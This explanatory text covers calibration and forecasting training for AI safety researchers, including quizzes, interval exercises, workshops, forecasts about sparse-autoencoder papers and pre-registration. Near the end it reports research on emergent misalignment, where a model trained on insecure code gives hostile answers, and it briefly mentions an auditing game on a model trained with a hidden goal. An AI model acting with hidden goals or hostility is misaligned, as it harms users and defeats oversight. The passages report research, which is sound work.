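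Forecasters can include some vaguer questions in a log by naming a judge. In one prediction, Open Philanthropy gave a 75% chance that an expert its staff trusted would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Taylor's round-up includes a $1,000 bet on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030, with a named mathematician as judge. A safety researcher could forecast whether a named sceptical colleague will find an interpretability result convincing in six months. The judge may be wrong, and the forecaster may get better at predicting the judge without learning more about the model. Including the question is still better than leaving it out, as long as the log records that the forecast was about an opinion.

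## Calibration training: exercises and what they improve

A prediction log gives slow feedback. A researcher who logs five forecasts a week needs more than a year to collect the 340 or so that would show whether events they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and many forecasts resolve long after the researcher has forgotten the reasoning behind them. Calibration exercises use questions whose answers are already known, so a person can get through fifty in half an hour.

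### Trivia questions with a credence

The simplest exercise is a quiz. The player picks one of two answers to a question, such as whether the Danube or the Rhine is longer, and gives a credence from 50% (a pure guess) to 99%. The correct answer appears immediately. After a few dozen questions, the player compares credences with hit rates, as in a prediction log.

The Credence Calibration Game is an early computer version associated with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. It keeps score by adding points. A right answer at credence p earns 100 × (1 + log₂ p) points, and a wrong one earns 100 × (1 + log₂(1 − p)), which is negative for any p above 50%. This is the log score, rescaled so that a 50% guess always earns zero. At 90%, a right answer earns 85 points and a wrong one loses 232. At 99%, a right answer earns 99 and a wrong one loses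 564. Someone who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time loses about 10 points per question on average, so they would score better by answering 50% every time.

Open Philanthropy later funded a larger calibration app, Calibrate Your Judgment, and made it free to the public. Sage, the charity behind Fatebook, runs a training site called Quantified Intuitions, with calibration questions about global problems and an exercise on past events.

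Quizzes like these mainly teach people how to use the probability scale. A player may learn that they are right only about 75% of the time when they feel 90% sure, but they don't learn how to tell a promising experiment from a hopeless one. In 1980, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested whether such training carries over to other kinds of questions.

### Ninety per cent intervals

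Researchers often need to estimate a number, such as a benchmark score or a cost, rather than choose between two answers. In an interval exercise, the player writes a lower and an upper bound that they are 90% sure contain the true value. The intervals in this example are invented, but the answers are real.

| Quantity | 90% interval | Answer | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year the Suez Canal opened | 1850–1890 | 1869 | Yes |
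| Height of Kilimanjaro (m) | 6,000–7,500 | 5,895 | No |
| Melting point of gold (°C) | 900–1,500 | 1,064 | Yes |
| Length of the Danube (km) | 1,200–2,500 | 2,850 | No |
| Year of Alan Turing's birth | 1905–1920 | 1912 | Yes |
| Year a computer beat Garry Kasparov in a chess match | 1993–1999 | 1997 | Yes |
| Atomic number of tungsten | 40–70 | 74 | No |
| Average distance to the Moon (thousand km) | 300–500 | 384 | Yes |
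| Area of Iceland (thousand km²) | 120–250 | 103 | No |
| Year of the Boeing 747's first flight | 1960–1975 | 1969 | Yes |

Six of the ten answers fall inside the 90% intervals. If the questions are independent, a perfectly calibrated person would get six or fewer only 1.3% of the time, seven or fewer 7% of the time, and eight or fewer 26% of the time, so eight hits would be no cause for concern. Six hits are also about 22 times as likely from someone whose true hit rate is 60% as from someone whose true rate is 90%. A score of six is therefore strong evidence of overconfidence in one person who takes the test once. In a class of 30 perfectly calibrated people, however, there is about a one in three chance that somebody will score six or less.

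Ten questions show much less about the size of the error. A 95% confidence interval for this player's true hit rate runs from 26% to 88%. If the errors are roughly normal, a 60% hit rate means the intervals should be about twice as wide, and doubling each one around its midpoint would have caught all four misses. But the intervals would need to be only 6% wider if the true rate were 88%, and five times as wide if it were 26%. The player should widen their intervals and then do another set.

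Hit rates are also easy to game. Someone can score nine out of ten by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one. Gneiting and Raftery describe a score that removes the incentive to do this. For a 90% interval, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the answer falls outside. The Danube interval is 1,300 km wide and misses by 350 km, so its penalty is 8,300. An interval from 1,000 to 4,000 km would have contained the answer, so its penalty would have been just its width, 3,000.

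### The equivalent-bet test

People often state a credence without checking whether they would act on it. In the equivalent-bet test, they compare it with odds they can picture. Suppose a researcher says there is a 90% chance that a colleague will reproduce a result by Friday. A trainer asks the researcher to choose between two imaginary bets, each paying $100 on Friday. One pays if the colleague succeeds, and the other pays if a spun wheel that is 90% green stops on green.

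If the researcher would rather bet on a wheel that is 90% green than on the colleague, their credence is below 90%. The trainer then shrinks the green area to 70%, and now the researcher would rather bet on the colleague. At 80% they can't choose, so their credence is about 80%. The same test works for intervals. If a player prefers a 90% wheel to a bet that the Danube's length is inside their 90% interval, the interval is too narrow to express what they believe.

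Because both bets pay the same amount, the researcher's attitudes to money and risk hardly affect the choice between them. The comparison fails if the money would be worth less in a world where the claim is true, as with a bet that pays out after a catastrophe. The test also only makes a stated credence match what the person believes, so someone who sincerely overestimates their colleague will pass it and still be wrong.

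### Forecasting the past

Trivia questions test memory more than prediction. Sage's pastcasting exercise is closer to real forecasting. It shows users a question that a forecasting site has already resolved and a date from which to forecast it. Users can search for articles published before that date, then enter a credence and immediately see the outcome and their score. They get feedback within minutes on a question that originally took months to resolve.

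The exercise only works if the user doesn't know the outcome. Users can skip questions they know the answer to, but a vague memory of a headline may still affect a forecast without their noticing. This is a particular problem for safety researchers who want to practise on AI questions, because they will remember how most of the notable events turned out. The questions left to them will be obscure or from other fields.

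### The Good Judgment Project's trials

The best-known trials of forecasting training tested a short lesson rather than these exercises, on volunteers who forecast world politics. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, ran randomised experiments in the IARPA tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. In the first year, the team randomly assigned 1,593 people to probability training, scenario training or no training. It also randomised whether they worked alone, worked alone but saw others' forecasts, or worked in teams.

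Each lesson took about 45 minutes and included questions to check understanding. The probability lesson taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from models, polls and experts, extend trends, and watch for overconfidence and other common errors. The scenario lesson taught them to imagine more possible futures and avoid predicting too much change. Participants then spent months forecasting questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. All had a degree and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, so they resembled safety researchers at least in education.

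*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) covers four years of the experiment. The researchers revised the lesson during that time but always kept it under an hour. The table compares people who had any version of the probability lesson with people who had no lesson. The paper's Brier scores use the scale from 0 to 2, so they are halved here.

| Year | Untrained people | Trained people | Untrained Brier score | Trained Brier score | Reported improvement |
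|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 119 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 | 205 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 97 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

Training improved scores by about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations across forecasters, after adjusting for question difficulty. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen trained forecaster would beat a randomly chosen untrained one 58% to 66% of the time. That advantage is modest, but impressive for less than an hour of teaching.

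These figures may be somewhat too high because Chang and colleagues analysed only people who had answered more than 30 questions in the year. In year 1, that included 152 untrained forecasters, 119 who had the probability lesson and 113 who had the scenario lesson. Mellers and colleagues report an average of 177 people per condition at the start, and they found that trained people attempted fewer questions. If the groups began at similar sizes, more trained people were excluded, and those who remained may have been more motivated. This cannot explain the whole effect, because Mellers and colleagues kept nearly everyone in their analysis and still found a clear benefit in both years.

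Practice without the lesson helped much less. In year 2, untrained forecasters returning for another season had the same average score as untrained newcomers (0.195). In year 3, the returning group did slightly worse, at 0.18 against 0.165. Returning forecasters had been able to see their own scores and ranks throughout. People chose whether to return, so the comparison isn't randomised, and a rank contains less information than a calibration curve. Still, the results suggest that keeping score may not be enough to make forecasters better.

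### What the lesson improved

Mellers and colleagues split the Brier scores into calibration and discrimination, and the training seems to have helped discrimination more. In year 1, training accounted for about 2.3% of the variation between people in discrimination and about 0.4% of the variation in calibration. In year 2, the figures were 1.8% and 0.4%. They report the year 2 calibration result as significant at the 5% level, but the test statistic they print corresponds to a p-value of about 0.052.

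One reason may be that these forecasters had little calibration error left to remove. Their curves were close to the diagonal, and untrained people were only somewhat more overconfident than trained ones. The largest errors came from forecasts of 100%, which were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Another reason may be the content of the lesson, since looking up how often similar events happen gives a forecaster new information about each question, which a trivia quiz does not.

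In year 4, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the lesson's ten principles they had used. Chang and colleagues found that only one, comparison with similar past events, was significantly associated with better scores. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, and questions with obvious precedents may be easier. Reviewing past mistakes was associated with worse scores, probably because people do this after they have made mistakes.

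Some of the benefit came from revising forecasts more often. Trained people made about as many forecasts in total as untrained people but on fewer questions, averaging 4.27 per question in year 3 against 1.90 for the untrained. Revising helps because the score averages over every day a question is open, so an outdated forecast worsens the score until it is revised. Chang and colleagues estimate that the extra revising accounted for about a sixth of the training effect in year 1 and rather more in year 3, but they found no significant contribution in the other two years. Nobody randomised how often people revised, so these shares are uncertain. Mellers and colleagues found that the benefit remained after they adjusted for how often people revised and how early they made their first forecast.

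Working in teams improved accuracy more than the lesson did. The project also took the top 2% of forecasters from year 1, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. They made 7.8 forecasts per question in year 2, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and had by far the best scores. Their results reflect a combination of talent, effort and strong teammates, so they can't show what training would do for anyone else.

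The lesson also didn't protect people from surprises. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and sensibly went lower as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On the modern scale, trained teams averaged a Brier score of 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.655 of untrained people working alone. One bad result like this is weak evidence about a method, which is why the trials needed 199 questions over the first two years.

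### Hard puzzles and feedback loops

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and they disagree about what counts as progress. Raymond Arnold of Lightcone has developed training with them in mind. Arnold (2023) argues in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* that people can learn to think better about such problems by getting good at inventing sources of feedback. He had tried simple calibration games, but they felt contrived and he wasn't sure they helped with real life.

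His starting exercise uses *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that require little formal physics. The solver works on a puzzle until they are 95% sure of the answer, then looks it up. They work out how they could have solved it better, and grade themselves mainly on what they learned about their own thinking. Then they choose another puzzle they expect to learn from. They occasionally check whether they are getting better at the puzzles and, more importantly, at their job.

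The 95% target makes this a calibration exercise, because the solver has to judge when they have thought enough. A calibrated solver would be wrong once in 20 puzzles. Telling that solver apart from one who is wrong once in five takes about 26 puzzles, according to the sample-size formula for prediction logs, and each hard puzzle takes much longer than a trivia question. Arnold (2024) says in *Rationality Research Report* that it took him 40 hours over two weeks to become noticeably better at the puzzles, but he gives no scores from before and after.

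In early 2024 he tried exercises on participants in MATS, the training programme for safety researchers. They included a one-day workshop based on the physics puzzles and follow-up sessions with three participants. He also experimented with graduate-level science questions and with finding a bug in a program without running it. The report describes what he tried and what he planned to change, but includes no measure of whether anyone improved.

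Arnold had earlier sketched a way to test whether the training works. A large group would work through hard problems from several fields, with each person taking the fields in a different random order. Along the way, they would predict whether their current approach would succeed. If the training worked, people who met a problem late in the programme would do better on it than people who met it early. The plan also included a control group outside the programme. Arnold called it fairly expensive, and his later reports describe small workshops instead.

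One reader of *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* thought the approach could be harmful. The reader argued that feedback works well in engineering, where people know what they are trying to build, but that in a young science they don't yet know what to aim at. This is a good reason not to choose a research problem just because it gives quick feedback. It's a weaker objection to spending some hours a week on puzzles, though that leaves less time for research.

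### Forecasts about one's own plans

Arnold's other main exercise starts from a decision the person has to make. In *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions* (2024), he recommends that they come up with at least two plans they believe in, then look for "cruxes", facts that would change which plan they prefer. They record a credence for each crux and check it later. Arnold thinks this has to become quick enough to do in the middle of other work, because otherwise people won't do it often enough to become calibrated about the things they care about.

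Arnold gives the example of a workshop he was about to run. A colleague predicted whether, six months later, any participant would have set a ten-minute timer to brainstorm solutions to a problem. This was easy to check, but the answer would not have affected Arnold's next decision, because he expected a first attempt to have many flaws. He instead predicted whether people would pay enough to support the workshops and whether his boss would want him to continue. He then redesigned the feedback form to ask participants what they would have paid.

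For practice, Arnold suggests unfamiliar turn-based video games, where a prediction about the rules may resolve within a minute. *Finding Cruxes* (2026), a follow-up, recommends practicing on everyday decisions. Before spending an hour on a task, a person can take a minute or two to ask whether it is the best use of the hour. When there is no clear outcome to predict, Arnold accepts predictions such as "a year from now, I will think this was clearly the right decision". He insists on "clearly" because otherwise the answer tends to be "kind of". Like other forecasts about one's own actions, such predictions may improve a plan but are poor tests of calibration.

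Arnold wrote that he had not yet done the work needed to demonstrate the technique's value, and that fewer than half of his promising ideas turn out well.

### What the workshops measured

Arnold's *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* describes a four-day workshop in 2024. Participants solved puzzles, attempted a hard science question until they were 95% confident, wrote competing plans for their own work and made many predictions in Fatebook. Nine people came and two dropped out. On average, participants would have paid about $800, and they rated the workshop 5.5 out of 7, where 4 meant about as worthwhile as whatever else they could have been doing. Arnold thought nobody had made a major change to a long-term plan.

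The report has no Brier scores or calibration curves, although the participants had made enough predictions to start a curve. A reader guessed that most newcomers would be wrong more than 5% of the time on questions they were 95% sure about. Counting right and wrong answers would have tested that guess. Arnold was unsure how far calibration carries over from one field to another, and hoped mainly that people would become calibrated about the kinds of plans they actually make.

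A research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety research group, attended a shorter version that October and described it in *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* (2024). In one exercise, participants had to plan a full solution to a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* without touching the controls. The research lead did three levels and noticed afterwards that they had made the same mistake each time, ruling out options too early because they were sure how the game worked. They valued the workshop at between $1,000 and $10,000 and guessed that its methods had already saved them several days of work.

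A commenter asked how they knew it was useful. They replied that it was still early and that usefulness was hard to measure. The commenter suggested checking whether the methods helped people with problems they had long been stuck on. That would be closer to what researchers need than a satisfaction rating, but without a comparison group, nobody would know which problems people would have solved anyway.

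Workshops of this size are too small to detect a realistic benefit, even with a comparison group. A trial needs about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation, which is near the upper end of what the Good Judgment Project found. A workshop for nine people would have to run seven times, with another 63 randomly chosen applicants waiting as the comparison group.

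## Scored forecasts of research results

Safety researchers have to judge, often every week, which experiments are likely to work. They can practise this directly by assigning a credence to what a study will find or achieve, then scoring it once the result is out. Trivia questions and puzzles give quick feedback, but mostly on subjects that safety researchers never have to make decisions about. Researchers can forecast their own studies or another team's. Other teams' studies supply far more questions, and the forecaster can't improve the score by working harder to get the predicted result.

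### Ten forecasts about one paper

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that describes a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people understand. On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten forecasts about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. His full wording appears in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold.

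Casper expected Anthropic to show that the features looked meaningful, but doubted it would show that they were more useful than existing techniques. The paper, published later that month, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Casper graded the outcomes below himself.

| What the paper would contain | Credence | Happened | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
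| People checking whether the text that activates a feature seems coherent | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats standard methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Evidence that the model loses unforeseen abilities while the autoencoder is active | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
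| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Using the autoencoder to detect anomalies without extra training | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Arbitrary edits to the model, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

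The penalties sum to 0.2226, so the Brier score is about 0.022. This is the best score these credences could have received, since everything Casper thought likely happened and nothing he thought unlikely did. If his credences were exactly right, he should have expected a score of about 0.104, the average of p(1 − p) over the ten credences. His much better score doesn't show that he was too cautious, because even with perfectly calibrated credences and independent outcomes, all ten would fall on the likelier side 25% of the time.

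The questions were also fairly easy for someone who knew the field. Casper had pointed out in advance that the three most likely items had all happened in earlier papers. A forecaster who gave 90% to those three and 10% to everything else would have scored 0.01, better than Casper did with his more detailed credences.

Casper also used his forecasts to judge the paper. He gave it 1 − p points for each item it contained, where p was his credence in that item, and took away p points for each item it lacked. The total equals the number of items the paper contained minus the number he expected. His credences sum to 3.74 and the paper contained three of the items, so it scored −0.74. He concluded that it had underperformed his expectations, and he began to worry that Anthropic's interpretability research was better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work.

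The score gives that worry very little support. If the ten outcomes were independent, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of about one, so a shortfall of 0.74 could easily be chance. A negative score can also mean that the forecaster expected too much. Over many papers, a calibrated forecaster's scores should average about zero, so someone whose scores average well below zero should probably lower their credences. Casper's better argument, which didn't depend on the score, was that Anthropic had not compared its method with those an engineer would otherwise use.

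One judgement call could have reversed the verdict. Casper counted Anthropic's work on safety-relevant features towards the 80% item but not the 25% one, because Anthropic had not shown that it could remove a harmful behaviour competitively. The 25% item itself only mentioned finding and fixing the behaviour, but his original note had said the fix would need to be competitive to be useful. If a more generous judge had counted the work towards both items, the paper would have had four successes, slightly more than the 3.74 expected, and Casper's Brier score would have risen to 0.072.

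### Why ten forecasts are not ten tests

Most of the seven unlikely items depended on whether Anthropic had chosen to write a paper about practical uses. If it had, the paper might well have included several of them.

Casper's credences for the seven sum to 1, so he expected one success on average. Another forecaster could expect the same number by giving a 20% chance to a paper on practical uses, which would contain five of the seven items, and an 80% chance to a paper with none of them. Under that forecast, all seven fail 80% of the time. If they were independent and had Casper's credences, they would all fail only 33% of the time.

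Suppose this forecaster is right about Anthropic and gives each of the seven items a credence of one in seven. Their Brier score will be 0.02 if the paper is about something else and 0.53 if it is about practical uses. The credences are equally reasonable either way, so the score from a single paper is almost no evidence of whether the forecaster is calibrated.

The correction for related forecasts, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, roughly estimates how much information is lost. For m = 10 forecasts whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the ten provide about as much information as two forecasts on unrelated papers. Nobody knows the real correlation in Casper's case, but a researcher who wants to check their calibration should still make one or two forecasts on each of many papers instead of ten on one.

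Sometimes the forecaster can also forecast the common cause directly. Casper could have given a credence that the paper would compare sparse autoencoders with any competing method, and then further credences for what would happen if it did. That would have separated a mistake about Anthropic's plans from a mistake about the technique.

### Forecasting what a team will publish

Later in 2024, Casper made eight more forecasts about what the next sparse-autoencoder paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI would achieve. A result would count only if the method was competitive with suitable alternatives. He put the chance of finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the training data at 60%, and the chance of each other result at between 10% and 20%. The other results included detecting anomalies and finding new ways to attack a model.

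A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "next paper" was a fragile basis for a forecast. If the team got a good result on any of the eight items, it would probably publish that result alone instead of waiting for more. It might also publish negative results or a study unrelated to practical uses. Casper's credences summed to 165%, but for a team that publishes one such result at a time, they can't sum to more than 100%, and the total should be well below that because many papers will contain none of the eight. The team member recommended asking whether each thing would happen by a given date.

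Casper replied that 1.65 items in the next paper did not seem crazy to him, though he agreed that the objection had some merit. Another reader suggested that Casper meant the next big paper, which would be less likely to report a negative result. That reading makes the credences more plausible, but people would have to agree on which papers are big.

The objection seems right. A forecaster could know exactly what sparse autoencoders can do and still fail on these questions because they didn't know how a team divides its work into papers. The Brier score might not reveal the problem. If the next paper contained none of the eight items, Casper would have expected 1.65 successes and got none, yet his score would be 0.066, which is better than the 0.14 or so he should have expected if his credences were right. Comparing the sum of the credences with the number of successes, as he did for the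 first paper, would at least show the direction of the error.

Casper said he would grade the eight forecasts as he had the first ten, but no grades seem to have been published. Later events suggest that grading them would have been awkward. According to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025), two papers found that sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines at detecting concepts and steering models, and Google DeepMind's team then announced that it would give the method lower priority. The team also published its own negative results, which one of its members had listed as a possibility.

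Anthropic used sparse autoencoders in an "auditing game", where four teams of researchers investigated a model that the company had trained to have a hidden goal. This was closer to a practical use, but none of Casper's eight items described it. It also might not have counted as competitive, because Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who worked on the game, later said that searching the training data by meaning had proved to be a good alternative to the autoencoders.

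A version of the first list with a deadline was easier to settle. The Manifold question asked whether at least eight of the original ten items would have happened publicly by 26 May 2025, in a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Any team's work counted. The question's author presumed that they had not, gave others a short time to argue otherwise, and resolved it as no. Three items had already happened, so a yes required five of the remaining seven. The answer would have been no whether none of those seven had happened or four had, so forecasters would have learned more from seven separate questions with the same deadline.

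Researchers can forecast a result correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and two people who gave it the same credence may disagree about what it means for their research. In one of Google DeepMind's negative results, simple classifiers recognised harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, including on unfamiliar kinds of data. Marks argued that this was little evidence about sparse autoencoders, because he would not have expected even a perfect one to do much better on that task. A member of the team replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against the method, and that the team had changed its mind because of several failures, including this one.

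### Choosing between two ideas

Casper's forecasts come from one person, whereas *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested the forecasts of 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Few studies seem to have asked safety researchers to forecast results. One exception is a survey about emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly.

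The researchers saw a goal, such as getting past a model's safety training, and summaries of two methods for reaching it, with all results removed. They had to predict which method won on more of the benchmarks. Both methods came from the same published paper, which avoids unfair comparisons between different experimental set-ups. The 45 pairs covered five topics, including alignment. Five people judged the pairs in each topic, and about two-thirds of all the judges had published on the topic they judged. They took an average of nine minutes per pair and wrote down their reasons.

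| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding papers | 29 | 64.4% |

The majority vote did no better than a coin. The best experts' 60% is no evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues chose these experts by their scores on the same 45 pairs. If five people flipped coins over nine pairs, the best score among them would average about 69%. The experts' agreement with each other wasn't much above chance either. Individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five coin-flippers.

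The sample of 45 pairs is too small to show that experts in general cannot pick winners. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of their majority vote runs from about 35% to 63%. The fine-tuned model led by only seven pairs, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in seven if the model and the experts had answered separate sets of 45. Comparing their answers pair by pair might be more decisive.

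The pairs were also hard. Wen and colleagues describe them as a challenging subset, and the fine-tuned model got 64.4% of them right, compared with 77% of all 1,585 test pairs. The experts might have done better on typical pairs, or in their own work, where they know the code and the data and can ask a colleague what has already failed.

Nobody gave a probability, so the study tests discrimination and not calibration. An expert who picked one method might have been 51% sure or 95% sure. Someone whose picks are right 48.9% of the time would be almost perfectly calibrated if they said 50% for each pair, with a Brier score of 0.25, but badly overconfident if they said 80%, with a score of 0.35. Asking for a probability between 50% and 100% with each pick would have taken a few seconds and produced a calibration curve, although the 222 answers would still have covered only 45 outcomes.

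### Confident experts who were no better than chance

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a study from outside AI safety, Dooskin (2026) did ask about confidence. The study used A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of a web page by showing each to a random half of their visitors. Dooskin asked 15 people with at least two years' experience of running such tests to predict the winners of 50 of them from screenshots. Every test had a statistically significant winner, and the old and new versions each won 25 times. After Dooskin excluded answers where the person recognised the test, 740 remained.

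The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they had high confidence. The paper does not give numerical credences, but high confidence must have meant well above 50%. The 95% interval for the overall accuracy runs from about 38% to 59%, so the practitioners may have had a little skill, but it's unlikely they had enough to justify much confidence.

The practitioners agreed with each other far more than with the results. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, pairs of them averaged 0.53. Dooskin calculates that the 15 practitioners were equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges, using the same kind of correction that applies to several forecasts about one paper. A majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, so pooling their opinions didn't help. They probably shared beliefs about which designs work, and those beliefs did not predict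 the winners.

Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells an AI system that competes with this kind of human judgement. The paper discloses the conflict of interest and labels the result exploratory. Web design is also very different from machine learning. Still, these practitioners had worked for years in a job that regularly produces clear results, and they had apparently not learned when to trust their judgement. Safety researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues could make a similar mistake if they treat agreement within the team as confirmation.

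The study also shows how a hit rate can mislead. In one group of tests, an AI system's most confident picks were right 75.8% of the time, but always picking the new version of the page would have been right 93.9% of the time. Hit rates for forecasts of machine-learning papers can mislead in a similar way, because authors usually publish new methods that beat the old ones. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time may have learned only to pick the new method.

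### Predicting a score

Researchers often want to predict how large an effect will be as well as which method will win. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) presents a benchmark for how well AI models design experiments, which includes a test of predicting numerical results. The test uses 1,173 completed experiments from four machine-learning tasks. For each experiment, the model received the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same series with their scores, then predicted the new score.

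Scores change a lot between experiments in some series and very little in others, so Jaffe and Sherburn divide each error by the average size of the earlier changes in that series. Suppose a series has scores of 60, 63 and 61. The changes are 3 and 2, with an average of 2.5. If a researcher predicts 64 and the result is 62, the error is 2 points, or 0.8 after scaling. Repeating the last score, 61, as the prediction would have given a scaled error of 0.4.

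Over the whole set, repeating the last score gives an average scaled error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561. No forecaster could reach zero, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. To estimate this noise, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds. They concluded that even a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average result would have an error of at least 0.211. AI models have closed about half of the gap between the last-score rule and that limit, and somewhat less of the gap between the best-score rule and the limit.

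The prediction results compare only AI models, the two simple rules and the noise estimate, so they don't show how well people would do. Humans were involved elsewhere: they designed some of the experiments, and 24 experts took part in the main benchmark. The models also gave single numbers, which, like the picks in Wen and colleagues' study, can be scored for accuracy but not calibration. The same experiments would work well as a calibration test if people gave 90% intervals for the scores.

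Researchers can use the noise estimate in their own forecasts. If repeated runs of an experiment have a standard deviation of one point, a 90% interval for a single run has to be at least 3.3 points wide, even for someone who knows the true average. A researcher who gives narrower intervals is overconfident. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest human participants measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it, while one of the best AI models rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

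### What a researcher can learn from the scores

A researcher could turn Wen and colleagues' test into a calibration exercise. Someone else removes the results from recent papers, and the researcher gives a credence that one named method beats another, along with a 90% interval for the difference. The researcher can check the answers immediately. Telling a 90% hit rate from an 80% one takes 85 forecasts made at 90% confidence, or about 13 hours at nine minutes each. Using one question per paper keeps the outcomes reasonably independent. The researcher can compare their score with that of a simple rule, such as always giving the new method an 85% chance of winning.

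The most useful thing a researcher learns from scoring their forecasts may be that their hit rate is close to chance. In that case they should give credences near 50%, and they might spend less time debating which idea is best and more time on small trials. Wen and colleagues also tested their model on ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. When a full test takes that long, a trial of a few hours that eliminates some of the failures is much more useful than another confident opinion.

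Published papers are a biased source of practice, though, because many failed ideas never appear in them. A researcher who practices on published results may learn that new methods usually work and expect too much of their own. The accuracy of Wen and colleagues' model fell from 77% to 63.6% on 33 pairs of unpublished ideas, which were included whether or not they had succeeded. The set is small and covers different topics, so the drop may have other causes. To find out how often their own ideas work, researchers need to forecast the results of their own experiments, including the ones they never write up.

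## Writing down expectations before an experiment

Researchers who run their own experiments have plenty to forecast. A pre-registered expectation is a credence about an experiment's result that the researcher records before seeing the result. It is much like any other entry in a prediction log, but the timing matters more because people find it hard to remember what they used to think once they know the result.

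### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff, who later studied calibration training with Sarah Lichtenstein, published the classic experiment. He gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four ways it might have ended. He didn't tell one group the outcome, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had happened. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

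On average, students who had heard no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. In a follow-up, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still favoured the outcome they had heard.

A shift of that size would make a calibration record kept from memory unreliable. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 34% but remembers giving it 57% would record a Brier penalty of 0.18 instead of 0.44. The students in Fischhoff's study were judging a war they knew little about, so the effect may be larger or smaller when safety researchers judge results in their own field.

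### How formal pre-registration differs

In medicine and psychology, "pre-registration" is usually stricter than just writing down expectations. Before collecting data, researchers deposit a plan that states their hypotheses, how much data they will collect and which analysis will settle the question. They are then expected to follow the plan or explain why they departed from it.

Writing down expectations before an experiment prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result. If there is no real effect and a researcher tries 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. Naming one test in advance lowers that chance to 5%.

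Writing down a credence of 80% doesn't stop a researcher from trying analyses until one gives the expected answer. A researcher can also follow a registered plan exactly and then claim to have known the result all along, because the plan didn't include how likely they thought it was.

The research on emergent misalignment used both methods. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. On selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, while the original model never gave any.

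The main set had only eight questions, and the effect might have depended on that choice, so the team pre-registered another 48. In the *Peer Review File*, which Nature published with the paper, the team explained that they wanted questions they had not used while building the datasets. The effect also appeared on the new questions, but less often. One referee pointed out that the rate was around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o, and the team responded by reporting much higher rates for the newer GPT-4.1.

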